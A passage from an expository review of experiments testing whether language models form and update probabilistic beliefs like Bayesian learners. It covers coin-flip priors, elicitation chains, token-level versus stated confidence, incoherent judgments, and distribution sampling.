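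The reply thus accounts well for the long runs of coin flips. It does worse with the normally distributed numbers, where most models failed within 50 steps although the prompt contained 100 steady draws. The reply could explain this only if a change were much more probable for numbers than for coin flips. It also needs limits, because every autoregressive model fits some prior over whole sequences. It becomes testable if it specifies which changes are common in text and what should make them less probable. For example, drift should shrink when the prompt says that someone shuffled the data. Even a correct reply wouldn't help the drug company, which knows that the order of its patients is irrelevant and needs forecasts that don't depend on it.

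A newer experiment gives the reply some support. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions and told it to answer each one repeatedly, one letter per line. With so few possible answers, they could read the model's whole forecast from its token probabilities at each step. In the example they show, the average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the early drift disappeared when the prompt already contained five answers the model had given separately to the plain question.

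One would expect this timing if the early answers are evidence about what kind of list this is. Kim and colleagues suggest something similar, that the growing list summarizes how much the model's answers vary. They also note that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. Even the full property wouldn't show that the answers reflect uncertainty about the question. A program that starts with a count of one for each possible answer, then draws each new answer with probability proportional to its current count, has the martingale property exactly without using the question.

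### A biased start or a faulty update

A forecast can be wrong because the prior is poor or because the prior is updated poorly. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* tries to separate the two. The researchers gave models 50 wordings of an unfinished sentence about a coin flip and compared the probabilities the models assigned to "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Every model favored heads. This may reflect word use more than how coins land, since a model trained on text that mentions heads more often should predict "heads" more often.

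Describing the coin in the prompt helped little. When the prompt gave the percentage of flips that land heads, models without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the figure was 0% or 100%. Showing the models actual flips had more effect. Three flips improved the forecasts significantly, though even 100 didn't bring the models fully to the right distribution.

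The researchers blame poor priors for most of the remaining error, but their own measurements fit this only partly. They showed the models 50 flips of a coin with bias 0.75 followed by 50 flips with bias 0.25. They then fitted a rule that multiplies all existing counts of heads and tails, including the prior's, by a factor γ before adding each new flip. Ordinary Bayesian updating for a fixed coin has γ = 1. With a smaller γ, the counts never add up to much more than 1/(1 − γ) flips in the long run, which serves as a measure of memory:

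| Model | γ before instruction tuning | Memory in flips | γ after instruction tuning | Memory in flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

With γ = 0.88, only about 0.2% of the prior's weight is left after 50 flips, so a poor prior can't explain a poor forecast at that point. For a coin with a fixed bias of 0.75, the forecasts would also keep varying with a standard deviation of about 0.11, however many flips the prompt contained.

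This rule's forecasts depend on the order of the flips. Starting from one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, it gives heads a probability of 0.64 after five tails followed by five heads, and 0.36 after the reverse. No prior over fixed biases produces forecasts that depend on order, although a prior over coins whose bias drifts could come close to matching the rule. The rule still passes both of Falck and colleagues' martingale checks exactly, because the rise in its forecast after a head and the fall after a tail cancel on average. It fails their third check because its uncertainty stops shrinking once the weight on old flips fades.

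In one study, Mistral's uncertainty shrank at nearly the Bayesian rate on coins with a constant bias. In the other, where the coin's bias changed halfway through, its fitted memory was only about three flips. If both results hold, Mistral gives old flips less weight when the coin appears to have changed, as a Bayesian who allows for changes would. The studies used different prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive. Fitting γ to the same model's predictions on constant and changing sequences would test this directly.

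*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on coins with a fixed bias. Each model received 100 flips, one per conversation turn, and predicted the next flip after each one. The researchers compared the probability each model gave to the answer "heads" with Laplace's rule. The smaller models' probabilities often stayed too close to 0.5, while those of the larger models frequently moved too far toward 0 or 1.

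Instruction tuning may contribute to the overshoot. Training on text by log loss favors accurate probabilities, but later training often rewards good answers, and the best guess for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads. Fan derives the optimum for one common kind of reward training, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales, where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With a reward of 1 for a correct guess and β = 0.2, a forecast of 0.75 becomes 0.97. But the smaller models were also instruction-tuned and often undershot, so instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation.

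Samanta and colleagues also compared different forecasts from the same model. The model saw up to 50 movie ratings from a user, then gave probabilities for which of four described types the user belonged to and for how the user would rate another movie. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably improve their rating forecasts. Telling the model to assume the type it had judged most probable could improve them. If all these forecasts came from one joint distribution, the rating forecast made without that instruction would already be an average over the types, weighted by their probabilities, so the instruction would change almost nothing once the model was nearly certain of the type.

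Both 2026 studies used open-weight models released in 2024. Nobody seems to have published comparable martingale or coin-flip tests of the leading models of 2026, so it is unknown whether newer models still show these failures. One obstacle is that the coin-flip method needs token probabilities, which closed models may not expose and which are expensive to estimate from repeated answers.

### Eliciting a prior through a chain of answers

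Another method works with text answers alone. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted it from experiments that psychologists use to find people's priors. For a coin, it has four steps:

1. Tell the model how many of 10 flips landed heads.
2. Ask how many heads to expect in 100 further flips, and divide the answer by 100 to get an estimate of the bias.
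3. Have a program simulate 10 new flips with that bias.
4. Start a new prompt with the new flips, and repeat.

If the current estimate is a random draw from the model's prior, the simulated flips have exactly the probabilities that the prior implies, so a draw from the posterior given those flips is also a draw from the prior. Later estimates in the chain therefore follow the prior too, and under standard conditions a chain from another starting point approaches the same distribution. This requires each answer to be a random draw from the posterior, with the same prior every time, and the program to generate data in the way the model assumes.

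Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds with GPT-4. The final estimates were mostly close to 0 or 1, which would mean GPT-4 expects coins to be almost completely biased. Chains run with people have produced a similar distribution. In another task, GPT-4 judged how strongly a protein turns genes on or off, and the researchers used the recovered prior to predict a separate set of its judgments. For proteins that turn genes on, these predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the judgments, compared with 0.85 for predictions from a uniform prior. For proteins that turn genes off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the recovered prior's typical error was slightly larger than the uniform prior's.

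*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) gives an explanation of the coin result that requires no prior. Suppose the model always answers with the observed frequency, so 7 heads in 10 flips lead to an answer of 70. The simulated counts then change until they reach 0 or 10 heads, and then stay there. A chain that starts at 7 heads ends at all heads with probability 0.7 and at all tails with probability 0.3, so the final estimates pile up at the extremes.

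Cui and Yu therefore varied the starting count. A chain that samples from a posterior should end with the same distribution wherever it starts. GPT-4o-mini failed this test, and its results matched the formula for a model that repeats the observed frequency. GPT-4o always ended near all heads because it avoided predicting zero heads. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B gave consistent results across starting counts. The two Claude models' distributions were centered on 0.5, while Llama's was skewed toward low values. All the models passed on a similar task about life expectancy. Cui and Yu didn't run the original GPT-4, so they show only that its U-shaped prior could be an artifact.

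Passing their test isn't sufficient either. Suppose a model has a uniform prior but always answers with its posterior mean, which is (k + 1)/12 after k heads in 10 flips. Its chain ends with the same distribution from every starting point, but that distribution is a hump around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.22, while the uniform prior is flat with a standard deviation of 0.29. The humps that Cui and Yu found for the Claude models could therefore reflect the models' actual priors or result from answering with the posterior mean.

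A prior recovered in this way might also differ from the one behind the model's predictions. *AutoElicit* (2024) examines this possibility for predictions from tables of data. It fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the language model's in-context predictions. The fitted parameters give an estimate of the in-context prior, which researchers can compare with the prior elicited from the same language model.

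### Different wordings, different priors

If a model gives heads a probability of 0.6 after one wording and 0.8 after another, the two need not be members of a credal set, because the wordings are different evidence. A single prior over documents can give different forecasts after different sentences, just as it can after different flips. For example, Zhu and Griffiths' prompt asks the model to imagine being a participant in a psychology experiment who has to evaluate a coin's bias, and such coins are probably less fair than those in people's pockets. The width of the range of forecasts would also depend on which wordings the researcher chose, as with checkpoints saved during training.

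On the single-prior reading, if a prompt's wording matters only as evidence about the coin's bias, its effect should fade as flips accumulate, unless the wording makes the bias nearly certain. Suppose one wording leads to a uniform prior and another to a prior that counts as seven heads and three tails. The predicted probabilities of heads are 0.50 and 0.70 before any flips, but 0.40 and 0.43 after 40 heads in 100 flips. A gap that stayed at 0.20 would need another explanation, such as a belief that the two texts continue differently whatever the coin does.

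Some differences in a model's predictions are hard to explain as responses to evidence. Samanta and colleagues gave models the same coin flips either all in one prompt or one at a time in a conversation. The smaller models' forecasts could differ visibly between the two formats, even though the format is almost no evidence about the coin. The difference shrank in larger models, which suggests that part of the apparent variety of priors in small models is error.

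## Token-level distributions and stated probabilities

A network trained on coin flips gives one forecast at each position, but a language model can give several probabilities for the same event, because it assigns probabilities to tokens and can also state them in text. The coin-flip experiments used token probabilities and the chains of answers used numbers written in text, so a prior recovered from one kind of number may not describe the other.

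### Ways to read a probability

The most direct method uses the token-level distribution. After a yes-or-no question, a researcher takes the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the next token and rescales them to sum to one. Another method is to sample the answer many times and count how often each one appears. For one-word answers, the two methods agree in the long run at temperature 1, where the program samples tokens with exactly the model's probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so a probability of 0.7 for "yes" produces "yes" in 84% of samples.

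The readings also differ if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Suppose seven in ten chains of reasoning favor "yes". The frequency of "yes" over many fresh samples is then 0.7, but the token probability at the end of any one chain may be 0.99 for whichever answer that chain reached.

A verbalized probability is a number the model states in its text, such as "60%". Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call this explicit confidence and call measures based on token probabilities implicit confidence. They also describe a method called p(true) for open-ended questions. The model writes an answer, then is asked in a separate prompt whether that answer is true, and the probability of the token "true" is the confidence score.

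### 0.7 on "yes" and "60%" in words

A model might assign a probability of 0.7 to "yes" when asked whether it will rain in Lisbon tomorrow, but output "60%" when asked for the chance of rain. Both numbers can be right. Suppose seven in ten people who answer such questions think rain has a 72% chance and write "yes", while the other three think it has a 32% chance and write "no". The best forecast of the next word then gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, while the average of the writers' probabilities is 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.6.

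The 0.7 is a forecast of text, and it is accurate if "yes" follows 70% of such questions. The "60%" is a claim about the weather and is well calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days for which the model says this.

However, the model also produces "60%" token by token. A model trained only to predict text gives that number a high probability because writers often put it there, whether or not it is an accurate forecast. A single prior over documents can therefore produce both answers, since the two questions are different prompts. It can even produce stated probabilities that contradict each other, because people often write contradictory ones.

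### Judgments that break the rules of probability

Such contradictions are common, as Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics, such as Greece leaving the European Union. The models gave probabilities for single events and for combinations formed with "and", "or" and "not". The researchers then combined the answers into eight expressions that equal zero for any coherent forecaster. Two of them are

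Z₁ = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

Z₃ = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

All four models deviated from zero in the way people do. The deviation depended on how many more plus signs than minus signs an expression had. Expressions with equal numbers of each, such as Z₁ with two of each, averaged close to zero, while those with more plus signs, such as Z₃, came out positive. The larger model in each family deviated less, but none was fully coherent. When the researchers asked the same question five times at temperature 1, the answers varied most for events with middling probabilities.

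Zhu and Griffiths explain both patterns with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment. It assumes that a coherent probability θ lies behind each answer. The judge draws N imaginary samples from θ and combines them with a prior that counts as β successes and β failures. The average answer is

(Nθ + β)/(N + 2β)

which pulls every probability toward 0.5. With N = 8 and β = 1, it equals 0.8θ + 0.1. If the underlying probabilities are 0.4 for A, 0.2 for "B and not A" and 0.6 for "A or B", the average answers are 0.42, 0.26 and 0.58. Z₃ is then 0.10 instead of 0. A bookmaker who traded at these prices would pay $68 for two tickets that together pay $100 if A or B happens, and would sell the equivalent single ticket for $58.

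The data don't favor this account over its rivals. If the judge had no prior but misread each sample with probability 0.1, the average answer would also be 0.8θ + 0.1. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would produce a stronger version of the same pattern, with Z₃ at 0.5. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results don't distinguish the Bayesian Sampler from its main rival, which attributes the bias to noise. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because de Finetti's theorem lets them write next-token prediction as Bayesian inference about θ.

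That argument depends on two further assumptions. The first is exchangeability, which the theorem requires. They concede that it may not hold for tokens, and a single question about Greece contains no series of observations to exchange. The second is that the model reports the underlying probability truthfully, which a gap between readings puts in doubt. The prior in the Bayesian Sampler is over the probability being reported, so even if the account is right, we can't infer the model's prior over tasks from β.

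Newer models seem more coherent, though not completely. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites a test in which GPT-5 rated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts in 18.8% of its judgments, compared with 58.5% for people. Jhang's own experiments included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. In all four cases, the probability of "A and B" relative to that of B was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher when each question had its own prompt than when one prompt asked them all. A shared prompt lets a model adjust its numbers to fit each other, so coherence within one answer is weaker evidence of a coherent belief than coherence across separate prompts.

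### How well each reading tracks accuracy and evidence

Steyvers and Peters distinguish two qualities of good confidence estimates. Confidence is calibrated if answers given with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time, and sensitive if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. A common measure of sensitivity is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-3.5 scored 0.78 on one set of multiple-choice questions. Steyvers and Peters report that studies consistently find token-based confidence more sensitive than stated confidence. They take this as a sign that models represent more about their uncertainty than they express.

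Sensitivity depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If a model gave "60%" whenever its token probability was 0.7 and "80%" whenever it was 0.9, its stated confidence would be miscalibrated relative to its token probabilities but exactly as sensitive. Lower sensitivity therefore means that the stated numbers lose information contained in the token probabilities or come from another source. Rounding alone could lower sensitivity. Suppose two right answers have token probabilities of 0.95 and 0.92, and two wrong ones have 0.88 and 0.70, so the token probabilities separate right from wrong perfectly. If the model states the first three as "90%" and the last as "70%", sensitivity falls from 1 to 0.75, with ties counted as half.

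In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) compared how stated, token-based and sampled confidence respond to evidence. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science, trivia and arithmetic questions, either alone or with a correct, altered or unrelated explanation.

| Change in the evidence | Stated | Token-based | Sampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct explanation added | Rose | Rose | Rose |
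| Right answer added, reached by luck or bad reasoning | No clear change | Rose slightly | Rose slightly |
| Irrelevant text added | Fell | Fell | No clear change |
| More reliable evidence in place of less reliable | Rose | No clear change | Rose |

On the science questions, a correct explanation raised GPT-3.5's average stated confidence from 0.85 to 0.94 and its accuracy from 67% to 84%. Text that conflicted with the correct explanation lowered accuracy but had no consistent effect on confidence. When given such text on the arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5 was right only 2% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 0.93.

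Kim and colleagues conclude that the models don't consistently follow Bayesian rules. But they measure confidence in whatever answer the model gives, and that answer can change with the evidence. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with 80% confidence and, after reading a misleading passage, answers "Lyon" with 80% confidence. Average confidence hasn't changed, but the probability of Paris has fallen to at most 20%. It would be better to choose one answer in advance and ask the model how probable that answer is before and after it sees the evidence.

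### Words and lists of estimates

Stating a probability in words like "unlikely" adds a translation step. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give numerical probabilities for 11 such expressions and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ordered the expressions as people do and agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most other expressions, their numbers were somewhat higher than people's. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at 51% on average and people at 37%.

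Asking for an explanation usually made each model's answers less variable but increased the differences between models. It also sometimes introduced new errors. When asked to explain its number for "impossible", GPT-5.4 nano occasionally reversed the scale or defaulted to 50%.

The researchers also gave each model a number from 0 to 100, asked for a matching word or phrase, and then asked in a new prompt what number that phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answers were off by 4.5 points on average, and GPT-4o mini's by 12.8. Four smaller models were off by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Because the prompt supplies the number, the error comes from the reporting and can't reflect uncertainty about any event. The size of the error gives a rough idea of how noisy a model's reports in words would be even if the model had a definite belief.

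Asking for several estimates at once doesn't reliably reduce the error. In one example from Jhang, a model read a description of a keen birdwatcher named Tomasz and estimated the probability that he both drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. The model gave 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five weighted estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, for a weighted average of 1.925%. The five estimates are not independent, because the model wrote them in a single answer, with the earlier ones in its context as it wrote the later ones.

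Jhang later tested four other models on problems whose exact answer follows from Bayes' rule:

| What the prompt asked for | Average error (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| One estimate | 5.1 |
| Arithmetic first, then one estimate | 0.8 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.8 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 |

Ignoring the weights when averaging the weighted answers changed the error by only 0.05 points, so asking for weights had changed the estimates themselves. On a different task, averaging percentages across two groups, asking for several estimates reduced the error from 7.9 points to 0.1, but asking for weights raised it to 2.1.

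### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

If a prompt asks for one draw from a stated distribution, the token probabilities should match that distribution. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a single draw from a distribution with 70% A and 30% B. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%. Swapping the two percentages in the prompt changed the answer to B every time, so the answer did depend on the stated percentages.

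Changing the temperature can't fix this. For some targets, the leading answer was more than 14 nats ahead of the next, or odds of over a million to one. Recovering a 70/30 split from that gap would take a temperature of about 17, but the provider allows at most 2.

The problem grew with training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Jang and colleagues measured the total variation distance between sampled and target distributions for OLMo 2, whose developers released a checkpoint from each training stage. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so a model that always answers A when the target is 70% A and 30% B scores 0.30. The average distance was 0.24 after pretraining, 0.32 after training on example responses, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after training on tasks with checkable answers. Additional training alone doesn't explain the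 increase, because a version of Qwen2.5 that received further pretraining, much of it on code, scored 0.17, compared with 0.20 for its base model and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned version.

One explanation is that later training often scores each answer separately. Either A or B is an acceptable draw, so a reward for acceptable answers gives the model no reason to produce both in the right proportions. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, designed a reward that does. They sample a group of answers to one prompt and give each answer the reward

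2 × (target probability of its outcome − share of the other answers with that outcome)

If a coin should land heads 30% of the time and half of the other answers are heads, an answer of heads gets −0.4 and an answer of tails gets +0.4. Before this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct assigned a token probability of 0.678 to heads for a coin described in the prompt as landing heads 0.5% of the time; afterward, it assigned 0.041. The model also improved on families of distributions that were not in the training data, but its sampling remained far from perfect.

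In these artificial tasks, the prompt usually contains the distribution, so describing it takes little more than copying. Jang and colleagues set a harder task, asking GPT-4o how Americans had answered 100 opinion survey questions. Its direct descriptions had an average distance of 0.22 from the real results. When it instead answered each question in the role of 100 different people, the combined answers had a distance of 0.46. The researchers repeated some pairings of person and question 50 times, and for over half of these GPT-4o gave the same answer every time.

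A model told to draw from a 70/30 distribution over A and B may answer A every time without treating A as certain. Its token probabilities describe what it will write, and after instruction tuning they may no longer predict what anyone else would write. So token probabilities don't necessarily reflect a model's beliefs better than the probabilities it states.

### A noisy report, two predictors or no stable belief

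Perhaps a single prior produces every reading, but rounding, word choice and a pull toward the middle distort the reports. If so, a correction fitted to some questions should make the answers to others coherent. In the example with N = 8 and β = 1, subtracting 0.1 from each average answer and dividing by 0.8 recovers 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, and Z₃ returns to zero. The evidence for this view would be good if one correction worked across many topics and the corrected numbers also predicted the model's bets.

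If the report is noisy, evidence should also move every measure of confidence in the same direction. Kim and colleagues' results fit this poorly because more reliable sources raised stated confidence but produced no clear change in token-based confidence. However, the test may have been too small to detect a change, and the models' answers could change along with the evidence.

Alternatively, training may have produced two predictors, one that chooses answers and another that states probabilities for them. Log loss on text shapes both at first, but later rewards can change one more than the other. Steyvers and Peters note that the human preferences used in training count against responses that express uncertainty. The growing sampling errors in OLMo 2 fit this view. A more direct test would measure token-based and stated probabilities on the same questions after every stage of training, then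 train one to see whether the other changes with it. The two predictors can't be completely separate, because they share weights. Arabi and colleagues found improvement on new families, which suggests that a model can learn to sample using what it can describe.

On the third view, neither number reflects a stable belief, and the model constructs an answer to suit each prompt. Irrelevant changes in format should then move the answers about as much as real evidence does, and no single correction should make them coherent. The small models that failed the translation test may fit this view. Jhang's results support it less strongly, because those problems contained all the information needed for an exact answer. A model that is off by 5 points when it answers immediately, but by less than 1 after doing the arithmetic, may have needed only to do the calculation.

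Different models and tasks may need different explanations. The gap between sampling and describing is best explained by a model having two separate predictors, while the incoherent judgments of the 2024 models look like noisy reports of something fairly stable. Larger models are more coherent, which is evidence against their having no stable belief. Researchers could test all three views by changing a probability encoded in a model's activations, as in the earlier experiments on belief states. If the model has one shared belief, both its token distribution and its stated probability should change. If it has two predictors, one can change without the other. If it has no stable belief, no encoding should work across prompts.

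### What a stated interval would have to do

A model that puts 0.7 on "yes" and outputs "60%" has not expressed the credal set from 0.6 to 0.7, because the two numbers may be precise answers to different questions, as the Lisbon example shows. Variation over repeated answers doesn't express a credal set either, since it depends on the temperature and would disappear at temperature zero. The five estimates for Tomasz come with weights, so they describe a mixture with a single forecast of 1.925%. Without the weights, they would be a list, which is a credal set only if the model uses it as one.

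Suppose a model gives the probability of heads as "between 0.3 and 0.6". Its interval for tails, in a separate prompt, should be 0.4 to 0.7. Its interval should also change appropriately with data, for example by narrowing as flips accumulate, as Walley's interval does. For a coin known to be fair, the model should keep giving the single value 0.5, however many flips the prompt contains.

A single prior can also produce an interval that narrows with data, so such an interval isn't enough to show that a learner holds more than one prior. After 7 heads in 10 flips, a Bayesian with a uniform prior could report a 90% probability that the coin's chance of heads lies between 0.44 and 0.86. That Bayesian would pay up to $67 for a ticket that pays $100 if the next flip is heads. Someone who judges bets by the worst case over a credal set, with chances of heads ranging from 0.44 to 0.86, would pay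 at most $44.

A test of choice could therefore offer the earlier pair of $45 tickets, one on heads and one on tails, in separate prompts. A model that states an interval of 0.2 to 0.8 and chooses by the worst case should refuse both. The test also needs a coin known to be fair as a control, since a model trained to be cautious about gambling might refuse every bet. With the fair coin, the same model should buy either ticket.

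The endpoints for one flip also don't determine which set of priors the model holds. If the coin's bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, two flips match with probability 0.68 under every prior in the set. If the bias can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the interval for one flip is the same, but the probability of a match ranges from 0.50 to 0.68. A model with a definite credal set should give intervals for combined events that are consistent with its intervals for single flips, and its bets should be consistent with both.
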